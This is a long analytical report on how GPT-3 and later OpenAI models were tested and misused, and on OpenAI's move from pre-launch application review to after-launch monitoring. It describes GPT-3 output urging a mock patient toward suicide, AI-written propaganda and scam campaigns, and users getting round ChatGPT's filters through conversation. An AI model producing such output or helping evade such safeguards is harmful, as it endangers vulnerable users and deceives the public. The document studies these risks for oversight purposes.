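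### A trial of medical conversation

Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire tested GPT-3 in six medical roles for Nabla, a French health technology company, and described the results in *Doctor GPT-3*. They do not say how Nabla got access. OpenAI's guidelines classed healthcare as high-stakes and listed diagnosis as an unsupported use. Nabla acknowledged this before testing the model anyway. It did not need approval for these tests because it was not launching a product.

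GPT-3 failed at simple tasks as well as difficult ones. It offered a 7 pm appointment that conflicted with what the patient had said about 6 pm. It found the charge for an X-ray in a table of insurance benefits but could not add up the charges for several examinations. When asked for a diagnosis, it missed a blood clot in the lungs in one case and mentioned a rash that did not exist in another.

The worst failure was in a mock counselling session, where GPT-3's output encouraged the pretend patient to commit suicide. According to Jason Rohrer, OpenAI raised the same danger almost a year later in the dispute over Project December.

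Riera and colleagues published selected conversations without reporting how many they had tried, so readers cannot estimate how often GPT-3 gave dangerous advice. They also showed that it could give opposite answers to the same question when they increased the randomness of its output. No real patient took part. The AI Incident Database dates the trial to 27 October 2020. It downgraded the trial from an incident to an "issue" because the trial did not meet its criteria.

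Nabla concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help with medical care, but suggested that it could relieve doctors' burnout by chatting with them. That suggestion is strange given the counselling test, since a burnt-out doctor may also be vulnerable.

### CSET's disinformation tests

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a May 2021 CSET report by Ben Buchanan and colleagues, examined whether GPT-3 could write material for disinformation campaigns. OpenAI gave the researchers free access. They tested GPT-3 on six tasks, with a person writing the prompts and selecting or editing the results.

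| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme | Excelled with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline or other short prompt | Did well, and more consistently after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to fit a chosen view | Did reasonably well, in a small test |
| Seeding | A new conspiracy story | Copied the style easily, but the effect on followers was unclear |
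| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of a particular group | Produced credible messages in minutes with human help, using stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages to change people's views | Changed some survey respondents' positions |

For the manipulation task, the researchers had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press stories with a strong slant. The rewritten stories scored lower for authenticity than the originals, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021), which covered a talk by two of the researchers.

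The persuasion task included a survey of about 1,700 people. GPT-3 wrote arguments for and against two policies, withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and the researchers chose which arguments to show. After people read five short messages against sanctions, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. IFLScience reports that respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when they already agreed.

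Wired's headline on the study said GPT-3 could write disinformation and "dupe human readers". The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) praised the research but objected to the coverage. It argued that GPT-3 often produced gibberish, that people had to select its messages carefully, and that troll farms already knew what to say. It also called the full-length articles almost useless for deceiving anyone.

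The survey tested messages that people had picked, so the objection about selection is fair. But a propagandist could also pick messages, and choosing a good one takes less work than writing it. CSET's own claims were also more modest than the headlines. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes its conclusion that no existing autonomous system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election. CSET said its study showed that automated disinformation was plausible but not inevitable.

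CSET's researchers also pointed to obstacles that would remain even if GPT-3 wrote better. Andrew Lohn told the audience that running GPT-3 at scale cost too much for individual hackers, though not for powerful states. A campaign also needed many social media accounts. Lohn saw little hope of detecting the text, so CSET advised defenders to look for the fake accounts that spread it.

### From what GPT-3 could write to what people did with it

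The studies showed that GPT-3 could produce harmful text, but not that anyone was using it to do harm. Only CSET's survey tested an effect on readers. Shevlane points out that later work on the dangers of language models called some risks "observed" when researchers had observed only a model's output. Shevlane wanted OpenAI to publish figures on how people were using GPT-3 so that social scientists could study its effects directly.

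In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested whether propaganda written by GPT-3 could persuade people. They started with six articles, each on a different topic, from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style guides, then generated three new articles. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent read articles on two of the topics and said how far they agreed with the main claim of each. For comparison, respondents also gave their opinion on the other four topics without reading anything.

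| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from prompts a fluent English speaker had edited | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were almost as persuasive as real propaganda, and with a little human work they were just as persuasive. This contradicts The Next Web's view that GPT-3's longer articles were useless. The 52.7% figure for the best articles somewhat overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers chose those articles using survey results that a propagandist would not have in advance. The original propaganda was also a fairly low standard for comparison, since only 38.7% of readers considered it trustworthy.

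*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* describes an experiment in which Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people tweets by GPT-3 and by real users. The participants could not tell which was which. They were also slightly worse at recognising that a tweet was false when GPT-3 had written it, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.92 for false tweets by people.

In these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw the text. A real campaign has to find an audience, and its readers can scroll past. *Generative propaganda* examined DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed disinformation operation, comparing articles from before and after the site adopted AI tools. It found that AI helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. This supports CSET's forecast that AI would increase the scale of propaganda, although more articles do not necessarily bring more readers.

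Many of the influence operations OpenAI has shut down seem to have found few readers, judging by its reports. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an early report in which no operation got beyond category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of a campaign's impact. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including covert influence attempts that may have had links to Russia and Iran. OpenAI later placed an operation it calls "Tech and Tariffs" in category 1 because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading.

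OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a likely reason for these differences. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the posting accounts seems to have mattered more than who or what wrote the posts. CSET made a similar point in 2021 when it advised defenders to focus on fake accounts.

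The same report describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit progress reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. According to those progress reports, the wider effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. McGuffie and Newhouse had warned in 2020 about models outside any developer's control, which this operation apparently used.

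State-linked groups have continued to try OpenAI's models. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. In August OpenAI reported banning Russian accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and the company has an interest in showing that it stops them early. A campaign that avoided detection could have reached more people. Even so, the evidence fits a narrower version of the original fears. GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda, but the people running a campaign still had to get others to read it.

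### How the programme differed from red teaming

Like red teamers, the programme's researchers deliberately looked for harmful output, but they published after OpenAI had begun selling access. The Middlebury and toxicity papers appeared in September 2020, about three months after the launch, and CSET's report followed in May 2021. OpenAI could still have used their findings before it opened the API more widely in November 2021, but the first customers were already building products. By contrast, OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it.

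Researchers largely chose what to test, which helped because outsiders sometimes found abilities that OpenAI had missed. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company's own researchers had tried to make GPT-3 write software, but that users with better prompts got much better results. But nobody had to cover the whole range of likely misuse. The Middlebury, toxicity and CSET studies focused on the model's text, and none was designed to measure whether an abuser could get past the filter, application review and monitoring that OpenAI relied on.

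The programme's researchers published their results, whereas a red team normally reports to the system's owner so that it can fix faults before others exploit them. Under OpenAI's research policy, as archived on ToS;DR, a website that tracks companies' terms, researchers were welcome to give OpenAI advance notice of a paper but did not have to. This made unflattering findings easier to publish, but it also meant that OpenAI might learn of a problem at the same time as people who wanted to exploit it. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* now asks researchers to report safety and security issues immediately through a separate disclosure programme.

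Under the policy, OpenAI may act on research about misuse, but it does not commit to fixing what researchers find. It responded to the disinformation research partly by studying the threat further with CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The study included a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021 (OpenAI, 2023).

Later tests of the bias that Abid and colleagues found show why fixes need to be rechecked. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the test on InstructGPT, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and produce less toxic text. They found few violent completions and only a weak bias against Muslims. But when they replaced the word "Muslim" with common Muslim names, violent completions became several times more frequent. ChatGPT, a later model, had a much stronger bias with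 either kind of prompt.

The problem persisted in 2026. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested six leading models on decisions such as hiring and lending, and found gaps of 9 to 22 percentage points between Muslim and non-Muslim cases with identical evidence. Instructions that reduced the bias in simple text completion left most of this gap in place.

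## What OpenAI said in 2022 that it had learned

On 3 March 2022, nearly 21 months after it began selling access to GPT-3, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, by Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and six others. Its central claim was that the company had learned far more about safety and misuse from its customers than it could have from research alone.

OpenAI qualified this claim in footnotes. It said that the lessons applied mainly to companies offering models through an API, and that it was not suggesting everyone should copy its approach. It also accepted that some models would benefit more than others from study before deployment, but did not discuss whether GPT-3 had been one of them.

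| Subject | What OpenAI first expected or relied on | What it reported in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of misuse | Political disinformation from GPT-3 and malware from its code-writing model, Codex | A much wider range, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role play |
| Length of harmful text | Long misleading articles | Length caps had little effect on violations, and short posts might be the greater risk |
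| Measuring harm | Existing academic benchmarks | The benchmarks often did not reflect the risks seen in practice |
| Training data | GPT-3 was an internal research artifact | OpenAI could have filtered out toxic text more aggressively |
| Safety and usefulness | Training models to follow instructions was long-term safety research | Customers strongly preferred the resulting models |

### The people OpenAI stopped

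OpenAI had focused particularly on influence operations since its 2018 work on the malicious use of AI, and it first designed its guidelines and detection systems around the risks that such research had identified. By March 2022 it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for many other purposes. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and it had anticipated other kinds but not expected them to be so common.

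OpenAI did not sort its examples into these two groups, but spam must belong to the second. Brown and colleagues had listed it as a possible misuse in May 2020, and OpenAI banned it on the day it announced the API. Racist role play is more likely to have surprised OpenAI. The May 2020 list was mostly ways to deceive or exploit other people, whereas someone acting out a racist fantasy may only want to read the reply.

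The general finding is believable, partly because OpenAI's early monitoring was biased against it. Monitoring designed to detect political content should make political misuse look more common than it is, yet OpenAI still found plenty of other kinds. This does not mean that influence operations were rare. OpenAI did not say how many of the hundreds were running one, and a state-backed group is better at hiding than someone selling fake pills. Its 50 political comments a day might be hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing copy.

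The word "hundreds" is also hard to interpret. OpenAI did not define misuse or say how many people it had checked. It did not define "actor" either, which could mean a person, an account or an organisation with 20 accounts. For example, if it stopped 300 people, that would be 1% of 30,000 developers, or 0.03% of a million end users of applications.

A larger problem is that OpenAI counted only the misuse it had found. It could have estimated the rest by having staff read a random sample of traffic, or by comparing two independent ways of detecting abuse. Suppose one method caught 200 abusers and the other caught 150, with 100 people caught by both. The second method caught half of the people the first one caught. If it also caught half of all abusers, there were about 300 in total. The two methods caught 250 different people, so about 50 went undetected. This estimate is too low if some abusers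 are good at avoiding every kind of detection, but it is better than assuming that there were no undetected abusers.

OpenAI had a good reason not to publish customers' prompts, many of which contained private or commercial text. It could have let an outside auditor examine a sample in confidence, but it reported no such audit, so readers had to trust its own account of its success. OpenAI believed that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but it described no comparison to support this.

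The admissions in the document are more convincing, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing them. But it did not say how long misuse had continued where it lacked a clear policy, as probably happened with AI Dungeon, so readers cannot tell whether the delay lasted days or months.

### The pilot with longer text

OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output to guard against long misleading articles. It later worked with a few customers to explore when it could safely allow longer text. According to a footnote, this pilot showed the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts could be the greater risk, because people could use them to amplify misleading content or make it look popular.

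OpenAI published no figures from the pilot. To check its finding, an outsider would need to know how many customers took part, how OpenAI chose them, how long the pilot lasted and which length limits it compared. The choice of customers matters most. If OpenAI picked established companies that knew it was watching them, few would have broken the rules whatever the length limit. The pilot would then show that longer output was safe for trusted customers but give little evidence about spammers.

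The number of violations matters too. Suppose OpenAI checked 10,000 outputs with a cap and 10,000 without one, and found 10 violations with the cap and 20 without it. The rate is twice as high without the cap, but if the cap made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen by chance about one time in ten. A small pilot could therefore miss a large effect, and OpenAI would need to report the uncertainty in its result.

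An outsider would also need to know what counted as one violation. A fraudulent 1,200-word article is one bad output if there is no cap on output length, but under a 400-word cap it might take three requests and count as three. Counting violations per output, per word or per customer could give different results, and none of these counts would measure how many people the article deceived.

Even a perfect pilot of long text could not show that short posts were more dangerous, but some other evidence supports that belief. CSET found in 2021 that GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on one theme. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a Russian network called Rybar that used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted as if they came from different parts of the world. But Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-3's full-length articles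 could be almost as persuasive as real propaganda, so OpenAI was right to say only that short posts "could be" the greater risk.

### Benchmarks that did not match customers' use

OpenAI used existing academic benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, but found that they often missed the risks it saw in practice. It explained in another footnote that some benchmarks were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations, while others were too broad and grouped every kind of offensive text as "toxicity". A single toxicity score is of little help to either a developer making an app for schoolchildren or one making a crime-writing tool, because they need to know different things.

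Some benchmarks also asked a model to choose between answers, although customers used GPT-3 to write new text. Others used prompts written in a different style from customers' prompts. A benchmark also might not test whether a model obeyed a safety instruction in the prompt. For example, if a developer tells a bot to talk only about deliveries and it discusses medicine, it has failed, even if its reply is polite and contains no offensive words.

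This is the best-supported lesson in the document. Markov and colleagues later found the same mismatch between public data and API traffic. Their paper and the Moderation endpoint, both released in August 2022, partly fulfilled OpenAI's March promise to release better tools for measuring safety.

OpenAI also used its new classifiers to remove harmful text from the training data of later models, which addressed the problem it had admitted with GPT-3. It warned that filtering could introduce new biases. For example, if a filter wrongly treats the word "lesbian" as sexual, it will remove ordinary writing about lesbians, and the next model will learn less about them. People also have to read and label toxic text to train the filter, and OpenAI called protecting those workers' mental health a challenge for the whole industry.

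OpenAI made less progress in measuring its models' effects on society. It reported that its internal studies had often raised more questions than they answered. It knew of large productivity gains in copywriting and summarising, and of jobs lost or created as a result, but did not understand the net effect well.

### InstructGPT and the overlap between safety and usefulness

OpenAI claimed that making models safer often made them more useful. Its main example was InstructGPT, its instruction-following versions of GPT-3. OpenAI had begun this work as safety research, but reported that developers "overwhelmingly" preferred the new models to the original GPT-3.

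*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made these models. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, some from API customers and some they had made up. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. Next, the model produced several answers to each prompt, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst.

The team used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores each answer. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a*−*b*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

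In the last step, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty discouraged it from becoming too different from the version made in the first step. Without this penalty, the language model could learn to write strange text that scored well because of mistakes in the reward model.

The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. The prompts came from customers whose text the team had not used in training, so the models had not simply memorised good answers.

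These results support OpenAI's claim about usefulness, though the judges were paid contractors and OpenAI gave no figures for developers' own choices. OpenAI said developers often had to fill GPT-3's prompt with examples to keep it on task, while InstructGPT needed fewer, which saved effort and left more room for other text.

The evidence on safety was more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it had no such advantage without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their models usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

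InstructGPT showed that safety and usefulness overlap when the user means well. A model that follows instructions better keeps a developer's customer-service bot on topic and is less likely to insult someone by accident. But it is just as useful to a scammer, so OpenAI still needed its filters and monitoring.

The InstructGPT paper also shows the value of outside scrutiny. Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin for pointing out that automatic scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, overstated their models' improvement. Evans and Lin had helped create the test, so they knew how its scores could mislead. Nobody outside OpenAI could correct its account of misuse in this way.

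OpenAI named two exceptions to the overlap between safety and commercial value. More powerful systems often take longer to evaluate and make safe, so a company may have to give up immediate profit. A product can also be useful to a customer but bad for everyone else. OpenAI's example was fully automated copywriting, which saves its users work but may fill the web with poor text. OpenAI promised to invest in safety research even when this conflicted with commercial value, but it set no budget or test that would let outsiders judge whether it had done so.

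### Joint recommendations with Cohere and AI21 Labs

On 2 June 2022 OpenAI published *Best practices for deploying language models*, which turned some of these lessons into advice for other companies. OpenAI wrote it with Cohere and AI21 Labs, which also offered language models through APIs. Its three headings are prohibit misuse, mitigate unintentional harm, and work thoughtfully with the people affected.

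The three companies said that all the principles came from their experience of running APIs. That experience shows most clearly in the advice on misuse, which closely resembles what OpenAI had done with GPT-3. The companies advised providers to publish usage guidelines, identify fields that need extra scrutiny, and prohibit high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. They suggested enforcing these rules through rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity.

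The companies hoped that their advice would also help organisations that published their models, but most of these measures work only through an API. The advice on unintentional harm applies more widely, because any developer can evaluate a model thoroughly, reduce bias in its training data, train it with human feedback and document its weaknesses.

The companies also recommended building diverse teams, publicly disclosing lessons about safety and misuse, and giving good working conditions to the people who review models' output. They said, for example, that reviewers should be able to opt out of a given task, which was one of the few recommendations specific enough for an outsider to check.

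Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CSET and Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford University centre for research on such models, all issued statements of support. None of them promised to follow the recommendations. Google affirmed, in general terms, the importance of "comprehensive strategies" for analysing models and training data. Liang praised the companies for taking a first step but wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help develop more detailed principles and norms. He added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

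The principles were voluntary. OpenAI and its partners called them recommendations and expected them to change significantly. They set no deadlines and named nobody to check compliance. Providers could choose which enforcement measures to adopt, because the companies wrote only that these "may include" the ones listed. Providers could also satisfy the advice on disclosure with an essay like OpenAI's in March, because the companies did not ask for figures on misuse.

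### Misuse figures since 2022

In the March document, OpenAI said it was "actively exploring" ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It does not appear to have published any for GPT-3.

The closest OpenAI came that year was with another product, its image generator DALL-E 2, which it began previewing in April 2022. The following month, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had created more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and at most about 450 confirmed violations.

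These figures leave out whatever the system missed, and the first users were a small, trusted group. But they include a rate, what it measured, and the share of flags that were correct. OpenAI could have reported the same three things for GPT-3.

The nearest figure for the API itself comes from Markov and colleagues, who found undesired content in 3.4% of randomly chosen texts. This measures content rather than misuse. A person who asks for help with thoughts of self-harm may produce text that a classifier should flag without misusing the API, and a convincing scam email would not count.

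OpenAI began publishing regular threat reports in 2024, and these are much more detailed than the two examples in the March document. The February 2026 report describes who ran each operation, how they used AI, and what effect they seem to have had. One case, which OpenAI calls Date Bait, was a fake dating agency that probably operated from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff and automated replies persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions".

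The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that estimated how much money they could take from each victim. OpenAI banned their ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The company judged that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify.

In another case, scammers pretended to be lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to earlier frauds. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated had issued public warnings about the scam, so OpenAI's account is not the only evidence that it existed.

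The reports now cover more of what people do without AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an October report on a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The centre recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They wrote much of its published research themselves, so a count of AI-generated articles would have missed much of the operation.

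Case studies like these help other companies recognise similar schemes, but they do not show how common misuse is, because OpenAI chooses which cases to describe. If a report describes ten cases, a reader cannot tell whether they are most of what OpenAI found that quarter or a tiny part of it, or how much of the misuse came through the API.

OpenAI does publish totals for some kinds of harm. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes reports of child sexual abuse to the police. OpenAI explained in its report for early 2025 that it may send several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that the total includes follow-up reports, so the figure is not a count of offenders. A rise could also mean that OpenAI had more users or better detection.

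The EU's Digital Services Act now requires some of the detail that OpenAI left out in 2022. The company must report its moderation decisions by type of violation, method of detection and restriction imposed. However, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the covered services as ChatGPT, its search function, its catalogue of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. The API is not on the list. The totals also require careful reading, because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content.

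The same law may eventually provide some of the outside checking that the March account lacked. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* reports that OpenAI had four months to comply with these rules, which include assessing risks to elections, children and public security. The Commission also gained powers to investigate how the service works.

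On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, on preventing violence and other harms and on how well its safeguards work. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the announcement came with new limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons. OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September.

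That number has much the same weakness as the "hundreds of actors" of 2022. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, no number of users or conversations, and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI claimed that referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a man arrested in Brazil and accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" in the new report, but has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or how often its systems make mistakes.

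## Why approval before launch gave way to monitoring afterwards

OpenAI phased out advance approval while it was publishing its lessons from GPT-3. It removed the waitlist in November 2021, stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later stopped asking them to register their applications. From then on, it looked for harmful applications after they had launched. Vetting began to return in 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic now use it mainly to control access to their most capable models, especially for cybersecurity and biology.

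### How the rules changed

OpenAI dates most of these steps in the changelog to its usage policies. The table also includes the end of the waitlist and the release of ChatGPT, which are not in the changelog.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What changed for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | Clarified that tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed | A product like Thoughts had no prospect of approval |
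| 12 March 2021 | Added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case | Developers could build in the precautions before applying |
| 15 November 2021 | Added content guidelines | The text mattered as well as the type of product |
| 18 November 2021 | Removed the waitlist | Anyone in a supported country could experiment at once, but still needed approval to launch |
| 25 October 2022 | Allowed launch without waiting for approval | Developers could launch after submitting a form, but OpenAI might object later |
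| 9 November 2022 | Dropped registration | Developers no longer had to describe their product to OpenAI |
| 30 November 2022 | Released ChatGPT | OpenAI now offered the public a general chatbot of its own |
| 15 February 2023 | Merged its use-case and content policies | There was one set of rules, with more specific guidance on high-risk industries |

OpenAI was still tightening its rules in early 2021. It called the ban on tweet generators a clarification, so it may already have been rejecting such applications in the seven months since the controversy over Thoughts.

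When OpenAI removed the waitlist that November, it credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely, its free content filter, and its ability to review applications before launch and monitor them afterwards. Review before launch was therefore part of OpenAI's case for removing the waitlist. As late as June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs included approval before launch among the measures they suggested to other companies, but OpenAI stopped requiring it less than five months later.

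For about two weeks, OpenAI seems to have compromised by recording each product's purpose without making developers wait for approval. Its undated App Registration form, which matches the October rule, let developers launch as soon as they submitted it, provided they followed the policies and sent a code identifying the end user behind each request. They also had to describe the product in about two sentences and supply a short screen recording.

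In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer described the October system as a sort of self-assessment in which developers could launch sooner but would probably lose what they had invested if they had misread the rules. On 9 November OpenAI dropped the form as well.

ChatGPT came out three weeks later. In *The Playground is Open*, a commentary for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) called ChatGPT's filters very basic and cited the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point that users could get around them through conversation. OpenAI was now running an open-ended chatbot, which it had told developers it would not approve. But because ChatGPT's users had accounts with OpenAI, the company could ban one person without shutting down an application that thousands of others used.

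OpenAI ended pre-launch review before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's popularity cannot explain the change. The company may have been preparing for the release when it changed the rules, but it did not mention ChatGPT in its stated reasons.

### OpenAI's reasons

A developer quoted OpenAI's notice in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company expected the change to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers".

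An OpenAI spokesperson explained the change more fully in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* on 1 March 2023. The article reported the end of review as new, almost four months after the changelog entry. The spokesperson said that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process" and that monitoring had "significantly improved" over the previous year. OpenAI would now find problematic applications by monitoring their traffic and investigating where necessary.

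The remark about approvals is the closest OpenAI seems to have come to publishing a refusal rate. It does not show that review was unnecessary. OpenAI published its guidelines, so many people who wanted to build a forbidden product probably never applied. Others may have added a filter or restricted the topics to pass, and their applications would count as approvals even though review had made the products safer.

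There is some evidence that monitoring had improved by the time OpenAI stopped requiring approval before launch. The company had released its Moderation endpoint two months earlier, in August 2022, and could ask developers for codes identifying their end users. But the endpoint did not detect spam or deception, and OpenAI did not publish how much misuse its monitoring missed or how long detection took.

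Those figures would help test the claim that the new system prevented more misuse. Suppose 100 developers want to launch abusive applications. If review stops 30 and monitoring finds the other 70 after an average of ten days, the public is exposed to 700 application-days of abuse. Without review, all 100 launch, and monitoring has to find them in an average of seven days to keep exposure the same. OpenAI's claim could be true, but only if detection became fast enough to make up for the applications that review would have stopped.

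### Staff time and friction

TechCrunch's reporter inferred two further motives. An automated system would reduce reviewers' workload, and it would let OpenAI accept more developers and applications while under pressure to make money. The company reportedly expected $200 million in revenue in 2023. TechCrunch linked the pressure to Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, but the dates do not fit, because the companies announced that investment in January 2023, after OpenAI had ended registration.

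Reading applications was probably manageable at first. If 20,000 developers each submitted one and a reviewer spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six people for a year. But the workload would have grown with the number of customers, and reviewers would have had to look again whenever a product changed.

Friction is better documented, because OpenAI named it as a reason. In March 2022 it had already said it wanted safety requirements that worked without "excessive friction". This explains the October change well, since a developer with a finished product loses money while waiting for approval. It explains the November change less well, because the remaining form took only a few minutes to fill in and delayed nobody. By then OpenAI probably had more to gain from dropping registration than developers did, since the forms and recordings were useful only if someone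 reviewed them.

### Competition and Latitude's change of supplier

Refusing an application prevents less harm if the developer can build it on another model. By 2022, developers had several alternatives. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, had published GPT-J, which anyone could download, and AI21 Labs and Cohere sold access to their own models. Meta had also given researchers access to OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, but its licence ruled out commercial use.

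OpenAI did not mention these competitors when it explained why it ended review, so their influence is an inference. The best public test of that inference is the case of Latitude, which made AI Dungeon and depended entirely on OpenAI when the two companies came into conflict over sexual content in 2021.

AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) gives the new supplier's account. Latitude approached AI21 just after AI21 launched its Jurassic-1 model, tested a prototype and soon offered it to players. According to AI21, OpenAI's policy on violence had restricted the swords and fights that an adventure game needs. Ryan Seamons, Latitude's vice president of product, said the company wanted a partner that understood the creative use of such models.

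Latitude also wanted to save money. It first used the largest version of Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, then found that a version with 17 billion produced good enough stories faster and at a lower price. AI21 had reason to make OpenAI look inflexible because it was advertising its own services, and its account does not separate the effect of OpenAI's rules from that of OpenAI's prices.

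Latitude used an open model too. An archived development plan from Latitude lists a new version of its Griffin model, built by fine-tuning GPT-J. Latitude's *What is Griffin?* gives the model's size as 6 billion parameters, about one twenty-ninth of GPT-3's, and warns that players might have to retry or edit its output more often. Griffin was available to all players.

OpenAI lost Latitude as a customer over its restrictions on fantasy violence, and the content stayed in AI Dungeon anyway. According to the game's 2023 help page, Latitude agreed with OpenAI's ban on sexual stories about children and kept it in its own policies after changing supplier. Competition weakened OpenAI's control over rules that Latitude disliked, but not over this ban, which it had come to accept. A spammer would have been less willing to follow OpenAI's rules, and could have used GPT-J without anyone's approval.

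Latitude's case shows that customers could leave, but not that OpenAI ended pre-launch review to prevent this. Latitude mainly objected to limits on what it could generate, and OpenAI kept its content rules when it ended review.

### What OpenAI lost and gained

Without registration, OpenAI could no longer compare a customer's behaviour with a stated purpose. If an account registered for answering questions about deliveries generated 3,000 affectionate messages a day, the mismatch alone would justify an investigation. Without a registered purpose, the same messages could come from a romance scam, a game or a novelist's writing tool, and OpenAI would have to work out which from the text.

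Some applications also became harder for OpenAI to identify. In the forum thread about registration, a developer asked whether OpenAI allowed products whose users supplied their own API keys, and another replied that there was still no definitive answer. Requests from such a product carry each user's key, so to OpenAI they look like the activity of many separate customers. OpenAI would have learned that the product existed from a registration form.

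OpenAI also gave up the chance to refuse an application before anyone used it. Monitoring can detect a problem only after suspicious traffic appears, and by then a chatbot may already have given dangerous advice or attracted users who will miss it if it is shut down. Developers lost something as well, because a ban after launch does them more harm than a refusal before it.

Monitoring let OpenAI better match its effort to where misuse happened. It covers personal use and products that change after launch, both of which review before launch missed. It is also based on what customers do rather than on a demonstration they prepared, and it lets a harmless product launch as soon as it is ready.

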